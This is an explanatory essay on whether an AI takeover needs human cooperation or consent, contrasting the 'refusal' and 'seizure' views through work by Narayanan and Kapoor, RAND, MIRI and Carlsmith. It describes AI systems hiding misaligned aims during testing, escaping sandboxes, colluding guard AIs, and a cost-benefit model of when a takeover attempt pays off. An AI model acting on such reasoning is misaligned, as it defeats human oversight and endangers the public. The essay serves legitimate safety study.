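# Human Consent in AI Takeover Scenarios

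## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain enough power that humans can no longer overrule them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, traces worries about such an event back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Most work on the subject concerns what AI systems will be able to do and whether they will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. But people also build AI systems, connect them to other equipment, pay for them and follow their advice. The question of human consent is whether a takeover could happen without that help, and whether refusing to give it would be enough to prevent one.

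Suppose a cloud-computing company puts an AI system in charge of its data centres. The system picked up a misaligned aim in training, but it behaves well whenever engineers are watching. One weekend it copies itself to servers abroad, which it rents with money it has made by trading online. It also hires contractors by email to install equipment whose purpose they never learn. By the time the engineers cut off the original, its copies are running power and telephone networks in several countries, and no government can shut the copies down.

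Suppose a country in which no AI system ever breaks a rule. A tax office lets one sort returns for audit because it does this better than the staff. Later the system also decides the audits, and some years after that it drafts the tax rules. Banks, hospitals and shipping firms make similar changes, and firms that keep human managers lose customers to those that don't. After twenty years, ministers can still legally overrule the systems, but the officials who knew how to do the work have retired, and no minister can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

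In the first story, people helped a great deal. They built the system, let it use the data centres freely and took its money, but none of them agreed to what followed or knew they were helping to bring it about. In the second, somebody with authority approved every step, but nobody ever asked anyone to approve the steps as a whole. The previous year's edition of the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), calls the first pattern "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. It calls the second "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Researchers have focused mostly on active loss of control that no human intends.

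### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. This definition is too narrow for a question about consent because it excludes cases in which people give control away. In the wider sense, a takeover has occurred if humans can no longer overrule the AI systems, whether the systems gained control by force, by deception or because people gave it to them.

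Disempowerment means that humanity loses effective influence over its own future, even if people survive. Bales divides it into three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and a disenfranchised population could still live very comfortably. This third kind comes closest to what most writers on AI mean by disempowerment.

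Takeover and disempowerment are distinct, because AI systems could gain some kinds of power without humans losing any. Bales distinguishes power over someone, which one side gains only if the other loses it, from power to achieve things, which both sides can gain. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and influential, and the patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to achieve things, because money and technology are useful for almost any goal. Showing that humans would lose by it takes a further argument. Systems with narrow, short-term goals would have little reason to steer civilisation even if nobody could stop them.

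Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. Official definitions tend to treat control as control of the AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to get done. For them, people are in control when they can choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and can then achieve those goals reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, which comes anyway, and nobody who wins an honest lottery was in control of winning. They list four things that control requires:

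- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call "requisite variety";
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

AI can damage any of these without gaining anything itself. A court that receives more fabricated evidence than it can check loses some of its control over how trials turn out, though no AI system runs the court.

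Chin and colleagues also insist that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. The ministers in the second story might lose control of individual audits but keep control of tax policy, at least for a while. A firm's directors might keep control of its profits while its customers lose the ability to get a decision changed. This matters for consent because the people who agree to an arrangement are often not the ones who lose by it.

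Extinction, the narrowest of the three outcomes, means that no living human remains. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish it from irreversible collapse, after which survivors can never rebuild, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose both their influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction. Human populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction must also explain how the last survivors would die. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, however, Dung counts extinction as one form of disempowerment.

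The outcomes may also be years apart. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which the researcher David Dalrymple put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away. On those estimates, people would lose the chance to refuse long before the worst of the harm arrived.

### Cooperation, acquiescence and consent

Suppose an employee of a freight company connects an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, to a payment network so that it can pay suppliers. Google has already developed a protocol for payments by agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes permission to initiate financial transactions among the deployment features that bear on loss of control. Now suppose the agent later uses the connection to rent computers outside the company's reach.

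Cooperation is any human act that helps an AI system gain or keep power, whether or not the person understands or wants that result. The employee was thinking only about invoices but still cooperated by supplying the means.

If the employee notices that the agent has no spending limit, finds this odd, and lets it pass because the project is late, the employee has also acquiesced. Acquiescence means failing to object or resist for any reason, such as fear, trust, boredom or not knowing whom to tell. A colleague at the next desk who saw the same screen and kept quiet also acquiesced, without cooperating.

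Consent requires much more, because the agreement must be informed, voluntary and given by someone entitled to give it. Suppose the company had explained the risks, including escape, left the employee free to decline, and given the employee authority over such connections. In that case the employee consented, but only on the company's behalf and only to a risk to the company's money. No job at a freight company entitles someone to accept a risk for the public. The other two conditions can also fail. The agreement is not informed if the agent conceals its plans, and it is not fully voluntary if the employee is threatened with dismissal for refusing.

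Consent can affect whether a transfer of power counts as disempowerment. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. But consent may not be enough to make power legitimate. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it depends partly on whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it. Players who had signed up for life with a coach they could never dismiss would be worse off than Allen's team, even if they had signed up willingly. A separate dispute is whether going along with a series of small steps ever counts as consent.

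### The obstacles between a capable system and a catastrophe

A capable AI system can cause a catastrophe only if several obstacles fail or the system overcomes them. Sienicki and Sienicki study these obstacles by taking one pathway to disaster at a time and asking which obstacles would have to fail at each step, and why. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. They also warn against treating any list of obstacles as a universal checklist, since a person with bad intentions can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy. Six obstacles still cover most cases.

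| Obstacle | How it gives way | Do humans remove it themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The system gains a channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, a software tool or a person who acts on its output | Usually, by granting the connection; a system may also break in |
| Resources | It obtains money, computing power, data or labour | Often, through budgets and accounts; a system may also earn or steal them |
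| Physical action | It works through robots, industrial equipment or people who follow its instructions | Mostly, by automating equipment or doing the work, sometimes under deception |
| Persistence | Its activity continues for long enough to matter | Partly, by giving it memory and continuous tasks; copying itself needs no permission |
| Human intervention | People fail to notice the danger or to stop it in time | Partly, by coming to depend on the system; concealment and speed also defeat them |
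| Recovery | Survivors cannot restore what they have lost | Partly, by letting skills and backup systems lapse; destruction can also do it |

Limits on access are the clearest case of an obstacle that people remove. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that containment can fail without a technical escape, because operators grant broad access to make a system more useful or convenient. They could often grant less. An agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot alter the records directly, though it may still mislead someone who can. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and deployment by humans in a setting where the system has access to cause harm or the opportunity to gain it. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto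 the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

People mostly give up control over access, resources and physical action by doing something, which is cooperation. They tend to lose the ability to intervene and recover through neglect, which is better called acquiescence. Switching a system off works if people spot the danger in time, can find the machines involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. Dependence on the system undermines the last condition. A hospital may keep the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down but have no other way to treat its patients. It has then lost revocability, the practical ability to withdraw authority without unbearable consequences.

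Recovery needs separate treatment because it does not apply to every route. Let $C$ be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, $E$ any of the three permanent endings that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish, and $Q$ the probability that humanity avoids all of them if $C$ happens. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

They give no estimates. With invented values of 10% for $P(C)$ and 90% for $Q$, the first term is 1%. The last term covers permanent endings with no disaster beforehand, as might happen in the country with the tax office. Stockpiles and emergency plans do not reduce it.

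### Three meanings of "decisive"

The claim that human cooperation is decisive can mean that the harm cannot happen without it. This is trivially true in one sense, because people have to build AI systems in the first place. The interesting question is whether a capable system still needs people once it exists. Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND, writing in Scientific American, lists four things that an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity: an objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help while it hides its actions, and the ability to carry on without humans afterwards. The RAND team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, which would make human help necessary but far from sufficient.

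Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI system already in control could order some people to kill others, or have a few people build weapons for a bogus reason, and could take as long as it liked. This reply does not dispute that the AI would need human helpers, but it holds that they would be coerced or deceived, so the AI could need people's cooperation without needing their consent.

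A second meaning is that once people cooperate, the harm follows. This is a much stronger claim, and it is false for most cooperation. Companies routinely connect agents to payment networks without disaster. The claim is more plausible for extreme acts, such as giving a misaligned system command of a nuclear arsenal. Even then, cooperation might be sufficient but not necessary, if the system could have taken command by hacking.

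The third meaning is the practical claim that withholding cooperation may be the most effective way to prevent the harm, lowering its probability by more than any other measure that takes similar resources. This can be false even if the harm requires human cooperation. House fires need oxygen, but removing the air is not a practical way to protect a house. Similarly, if a system needs only one willing supplier among thousands, no single supplier's refusal achieves much. The practical claim can also be true when cooperation isn't necessary. Locking the front door may be the best precaution against burglars even though some of them could climb through a window, and strict limits on access might likewise prevent most disasters without stopping the most capable systems.

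Four views give different answers. The refusal view is that AI can cause a catastrophe only if humans build it, connect it, depend on it and obey it, so people can prevent the harm by refusing. The seizure view, for which Dung offers one argument, is that capable and misaligned systems could take power whether or not anyone permits it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend the gradual view, that humanity could lose its influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no coordinated seizure of power. The handover view is that people should deliberately give AI systems lasting authority. This view is part of what critics have called "handoverism" since autumn 2026.

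## The view that catastrophe needs human help and can therefore be refused

A chess program can beat every human player, but anyone can still close the laptop it runs on. People who hold the refusal view think something similar is true of far more capable systems. Skill does not by itself give a system a bank account, a factory or the authority to sign contracts. People grant those things, so they can refuse to.

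The main proponents of this view want people to refuse particular grants of power to AI, such as a login that a system does not need or command of a weapon, rather than AI altogether. Some of them oppose limits on who may have powerful models, and RAND's Michael Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, rejects a shutdown of AI development because people care a great deal about the benefits. The case for selective refusal combines recent work on AI with a much older argument about why people obey their rulers.

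### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first part of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They argue that debates about superintelligence wrongly focus on intelligence instead of power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools and argue that people can use it to keep other AI systems in check.

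Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual worry into two causal steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they look for ways to prevent one of the two steps. People who expect superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first and try to ensure that a very powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from acquiring that much power, so that less depends on their aims.

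Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering. In computer security, under the principle of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. An agent that books travel, for example, might get only a calendar and a payment card with a low limit. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset safety threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action would work, because they expect the reviewer to start approving actions without checking them, or the firm to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits before and during deployment, and monitoring that alerts people when something unusual happens.

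*AI as Normal Technology* responds to the worry that organisations will not be so careful by arguing that systems have to prove reliable before they are given access. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down at once, and nobody would then put the same system in charge of a factory. The example answers a famous thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor call that danger speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to settle the question.

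Proponents of this view also cite cases in which people did refuse. Cruise deployed its self-driving cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Nuclear power met a public backlash in many countries because accidents harm people nearby, and the backlash is widely thought to have severely held back the industry.

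In both cases the harm was easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a serious gap for anyone applying their argument to a takeover. The argument covers banks and hospitals much better than it covers armies, which could grant an AI system the most dangerous kinds of access.

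A harder problem for earned access is a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can look for signs of it by examining a system's internals and by using other AI systems. If these checks miss it, financial controls and safety rules offer further protection. But if all these methods fail, earned access will favour the systems that can deceive the longest, since each test they pass brings them more access. Permissions also do little against a system that can break in, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face.

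Access controls also depend on the people who administer them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in existing persuasion tests had little or nothing to lose; in one test, a subject could lose a £20 bonus to charity. The criticism is fair, but the prediction remains untested. The prediction is also too narrow to establish that people can refuse to help an AI, because they could help it without knowingly acting against their own interests, for example by renting a server to an anonymous customer.

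### How the argument changed in 2026

The 2025 essay has little on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5. They did not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it. For example, a system cannot grant itself an operating licence by rewriting its own code. The words "and should be" make the claim partly advice as well as partly a forecast, and the external limits will hold only if people maintain them.

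By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had joined Rishi Bommasani to found a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society, but measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement is now the first item on their research agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. Their doubts about an imminent explosion of progress now rest partly on their own experiment, in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

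Their view of institutions has also shifted. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that market forces, helped by regulation, would do most to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. They criticise both those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and those who think superintelligence will remove all such obstacles. Resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, was already their main policy in 2025, and they now call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

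The newer position supports the refusal view less than the older one does. If institutions need serious reform to keep doing their job, it isn't safe to assume they will refuse dangerous requests by default.

### Who keeps the machines running

AI systems also depend on people physically, because they run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. How long a system could run without human help depends on which of these it loses first.

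Electricity is an AI's most urgent need. A data centre that loses its connection to the grid typically has enough diesel to run for a day or two. The grid depends on a large workforce, including more than 100,000 people who install and repair power lines in the United States alone. A gas-fired power station needs a constant supply of fuel, and a nuclear reactor usually needs refuelling every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels can work for years with little attention, so an AI system small enough to run on them might outlast a larger one.

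Computer hardware fails more slowly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours. Software handled almost all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. GPU problems caused nearly 60% of the interruptions. Even if each of those had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about a tenth of its chips in a year at that rate. A data centre that kept its power and cooling but lost its repair staff might therefore decline over several years.

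New chips would be much harder to get. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of those chips, employs more than 80,000 people. An AI system that lost the cooperation of these companies and their suppliers could keep using the chips it had but could not easily get more.

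Robots cannot yet take over this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers worldwide. Most are arms that repeat a task such as welding or moving parts, and people install and repair them. Humanoid robots could in principle do more varied jobs, but the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 in 2025. Even jobs that look simple involve many tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who also inspect and repair their trucks, secure their loads, keep food cold and deal with people at terminals. Levy expects these tasks to remain hard to automate for much longer than highway driving.

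Robots could change the balance. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition of robots that includes drones, autonomous cars and household machines, and estimate that millions are already in use. They think engineers still have many problems to solve before AI models can control robots well in general, but find it plausible that a robot with general abilities could arrive in the near future. Their main worry is that a security flaw shared by many robots could let a hostile state or a rogue AI system take control of all of them at once.

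Vermeer and colleagues describe an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads and railways. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. They warn that there may not be enough trained people to repair the damage, because robots will have taken over much of that work. Society would then depend on robots for repairs, whereas today the machines depend on people.

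### RAND's study of extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

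The RAND team found no plausible route from nuclear weapons to extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) recounts how the team also considered ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. Without anyone giving it authority, an AI system could also deceive officials with false messages or sensor data, or gain control through computer networks.

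Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill them too. For the physical work, it would need human helpers or generally capable robots. The team judged, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". The team could neither rule this route out nor establish that it was likely.

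Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat, although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide their purpose from international monitors.

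The team concluded that none of these routes would plausibly lead to extinction unless somebody intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be very large. Vermeer grants that someone could plausibly, and perhaps by accident, build a system that met all four of the team's requirements, including an objective of extinction and the ability to carry on without people. The routes could also reinforce one another. For example, a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear strikes hit the places where survivors had gathered. Vermeer's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. All of these would make a disaster harder to cause or easier to survive, whether or not AI caused it.

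The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be difficult, but much weaker evidence about takeover. Dependence on people is an especially strong obstacle to extinction, because a system that killed its maintainers would soon lose its electricity. But a system could escape human control and leave its maintainers alive and at work, much as kings, for most of recorded history, ruled the farmers they depended on for food.

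### Why rulers need the ruled

The French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asked around 1550 how one man could dominate millions. He wrote in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that all the others that spy and fight for him belong to his subjects. If they stop supporting him, he will fall without being attacked, like a huge statue that has lost its pedestal. La Boétie explained that this seldom happens because people who grow up under a tyrant take their condition for granted, and many of them profit from it. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's gains, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred.

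David Hume made a similar argument in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741). The governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Hume used "opinion" to mean people's belief that a government is useful to them and has a right to rule. A despot might drive ordinary subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion", since nobody else was strong enough to force the guards to obey.

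In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a strategy. He argued that rulers draw their power from authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and attitudes, material resources and the ability to punish, all of which depend on people's obedience. He listed 198 methods of nonviolent resistance, including strikes and boycotts. The failed coup in Berlin in March 1920 shows how this can work. Troops who supported Wolfgang Kapp occupied the city, and the elected government fled. Workers went on strike and cut off transport, gas and electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

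In some ways the theory fits AI better than it fits kings. A king under siege can live on stored grain for months, while an AI system needs a constant supply of electricity. People supplied every camera, robot and bank account it uses, just as subjects supplied the tyrant's eyes and hands in La Boétie's account. People also follow an AI system's advice for some of the reasons Sharp gave for obeying rulers, such as habit, self-interest and lack of confidence in their own judgement, all of which experience or argument can change.

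But Hume's remark about the guards exposes a weakness in the comparison. Human guards may come to sympathise with a crowd and go home, but robot guards will not, though someone might disable them. The Berlin strike succeeded because the strikers did the work that kept the city and the state going. If software had run the power stations and the central bank, a strike would have stopped very little.

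The theory therefore applies to an AI system only if the system continually needs something from people, cannot quickly replace them if they stop providing it, and cannot force them back to work without relying on other people, who could also refuse. The last condition could fail first, because a system could make refusal dangerous before it had enough robots to replace most human labour. A system with a modest number of armed robots could not run a chip plant, but it might be able to coerce the technicians who do.

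### Knowledge, time and lasting dependence

People can refuse to help with a plan only if they recognise it. An AI system might deceive its helpers or, as Existential Risk Observatory suggests, steal money and hire them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who wants to trick a company's employee by email. The attacker collects information from social media, then picks a target, then writes a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, so, they argue, an AI model often cannot tell whether it is working for a marketer or a criminal. A human worker who does one small part of a large plan has the same difficulty.

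General rules can solve part of this problem because they do not require anyone to guess a customer's purpose. A company that makes DNA to order can screen every order for dangerous sequences, whoever sent it. Narayanan and Kapoor think procurement and screening are the best points at which to stop biological weapons. But such rules protect only against dangers somebody has foreseen, and a single supplier who ignores them may defeat them.

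Refusal must also come early enough, because it is much easier to deny a system access before anyone relies on it than to take the access away later. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, which would give people many chances to refuse. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. But AI adoption could be slow on average and still be fast in a few places, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe if those places include weapons or power grids.

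RAND researchers who have rehearsed a crisis are more concerned about timing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. Their choices suggest that a government could decide to resist and still not know how. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to start building institutions now to manage the risk from robots, because they think it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived.

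Finally, the view assumes that AI will keep needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it always will. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025 and say they do not know what comes after it. RAND's findings on extinction have a similar limit, since capable robots would remove one of the main obstacles the team identified. Companies are trying to build such robots, partly to offset expected labor shortages.

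People could deliberately keep AI dependent on them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation does not amount to disempowerment as long as people retain effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For robots, Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised designs and bans on combinations of abilities that pose excessive risks. They are most concerned about general AI in a robot with high mobility, dexterous hands and a powerful onboard computer. A welding arm cannot repair a power station, whatever software controls it. But Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, such restrictions that would not put economic competitiveness at risk. A robot that can repair almost anything is worth more to a buyer than one that can only weld, and the same versatility would let an AI system manage without human repairers.

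## The view that AI could take power without being given it

Most people who hold the seizure view agree that AI systems depend on people today, but deny that people could therefore block a takeover by refusing to help. They think a capable system could get help from people who do not know what they are helping with, and keep doing so until machines did the work instead.

People who worry about this disagree widely about how likely it is. In *The Problem* (2025), the research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon take aggressive action. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he raised this to more than 10% the following year. The two estimates cover somewhat different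 outcomes but start from much the same argument.

### Aims, power and concealment

The argument starts from customers' demand for AI that can manage long projects, such as a company's five-year expansion. Such a system has to make plans, carry them out and find another way when something goes wrong. MIRI considers solving problems over a long period to be essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which responds to every obstacle with a new line of play and never goes easy on an opponent, without needing any feelings about winning. MIRI expects AI systems that are smarter than people to be just as persistent outside chess, so they would treat a person trying to switch them off as another obstacle.

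Carlsmith sets out the requirements more carefully in a later essay, *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025). The system must choose among plans, stick to the one it chooses, and know enough about the world to consider plans that involve seizing power. Some of its aims must concern results in the world that are far enough ahead for power to be useful. Developers are already trying to build most of these traits, because a good assistant or employee needs them. Carlsmith is less sure about the time horizon. Many commercial tasks are short, and a system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has no time to break into a data centre for extra computing power, even if that would help.

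The next step in the argument is that power helps with most aims. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating this claim from the claim that a superintelligent system would pursue power. People often conflate the two, but the paper explains that one can accept the first and still doubt the second. Most café owners would find it useful to own the whole street, but few try to, because of the expense, the law and some regard for the neighbours.

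The danger depends largely on the system's aims, which MIRI thinks probably won't be good because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, but nobody chooses the aims that produce the behaviour, and nobody can yet check them reliably. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until people invented junk food. Bales notes that the prediction could fail, for example, if developers have enough control, however imperfect, to instil a minimal respect for people, or if training leaves a system with firm limits on the means it will use.

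The last step in the argument is that a misaligned system that could not yet win a conflict would do best to behave well, since an early attempt to take power would lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down. MIRI remarks that even fairly unintelligent people can act nice until an opportunity arrives. Testing is therefore of limited use, because how a system behaves while it is weak reveals very little about what it would do once it could win.

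This premise makes the theory hard to test, because a well-behaved system could have good aims or could be waiting to act on bad ones. Systems that are bad at hiding their aims would provide better evidence. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept the instructions secret during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. The researchers had planted the aim, so the experiment is evidence that a hidden aim can survive testing, but not that one would arise on its own.

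### When a takeover attempt would be rational

Carlsmith's main addition is an account of when an attempt would be worthwhile by the system's own standards. The essay uses the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she will have to live abroad under a false name. If she fails, she may go to prison. Her alternative is to keep her job.

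Carlsmith presents this in words and diagrams, but it is easy to write in symbols. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $V_S$ the value of success after subtracting whatever she dislikes about the means, $V_F$ the value of failure, and $V_N$ the value of carrying on as normal. Provided that she prefers success to failure, the theft is rational for her if

$$p\,V_S + (1-p)\,V_F > V_N, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{V_N - V_F}{V_S - V_F}.$$

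With invented values of 6 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for her job, she would need at least a 62.5% chance of success to be tempted, so she stays honest at even odds. If she hated her job enough to value it at −3, she would need only about a 44% chance, and even odds would tempt her.

The same calculation applies to an AI system, with the values set by its aims. Developers can change those values, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or change what the system can do, which Carlsmith calls option control. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege and a supplier's refusal to sell are both forms of option control. Neither motivation control nor option control has to be perfect, just as societies prevent most theft by teaching children that it is wrong and by locking things up.

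The calculation is much simpler if the system is almost certain to win, because failure then hardly matters and any gain over the best peaceful option is enough to favor a takeover attempt. A system with many routes to victory could also choose one that avoids anything it is averse to doing. Earlier writers, most famously the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concentrated on this case, in which one system has a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. Carlsmith thinks that arguments about AI takeover, including some of Carlsmith's own earlier work, relied on this case without examining the trade-offs a weaker system would face.

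Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain. The first superintelligent system would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker ones, some of which would have spent months improving security against it. Rival companies would have powerful systems too. But people would then be relying on AI systems to guard other AI systems. The guards could collude with the system they were watching, or stop following instructions at the same time.

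Carlsmith therefore expects the world to reach what the essay calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people would still be in charge only because their restrictions on AI were working or because systems with a real chance of taking power had not tried to. Refusal could still protect people, but it would have to keep working against systems looking for a way around it.

### Winning by speed or by numbers

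MIRI asks readers to imagine AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that their research would not speed up as much as their thinking, because experiments take time. It expects such an AI to rely on careful planning and simulation, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which it could build and test quickly.

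This is the most speculative part of MIRI's case. Two centuries of thought might produce a way to make chips without today's vast supply chain, or only an excellent plan that still needs it. Nobody can know which in advance, and MIRI itself holds that the details of what a superintelligence would do can't be predicted.

Holden Karnofsky, who has long funded work on AI risk, thinks that superintelligence isn't necessary. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky supposes that somebody trains one system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could then use the same computers to run a great many copies. For illustration, suppose that training takes $10^{30}$ operations and that each copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so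 the number of copies that could run for a year is

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}.$$

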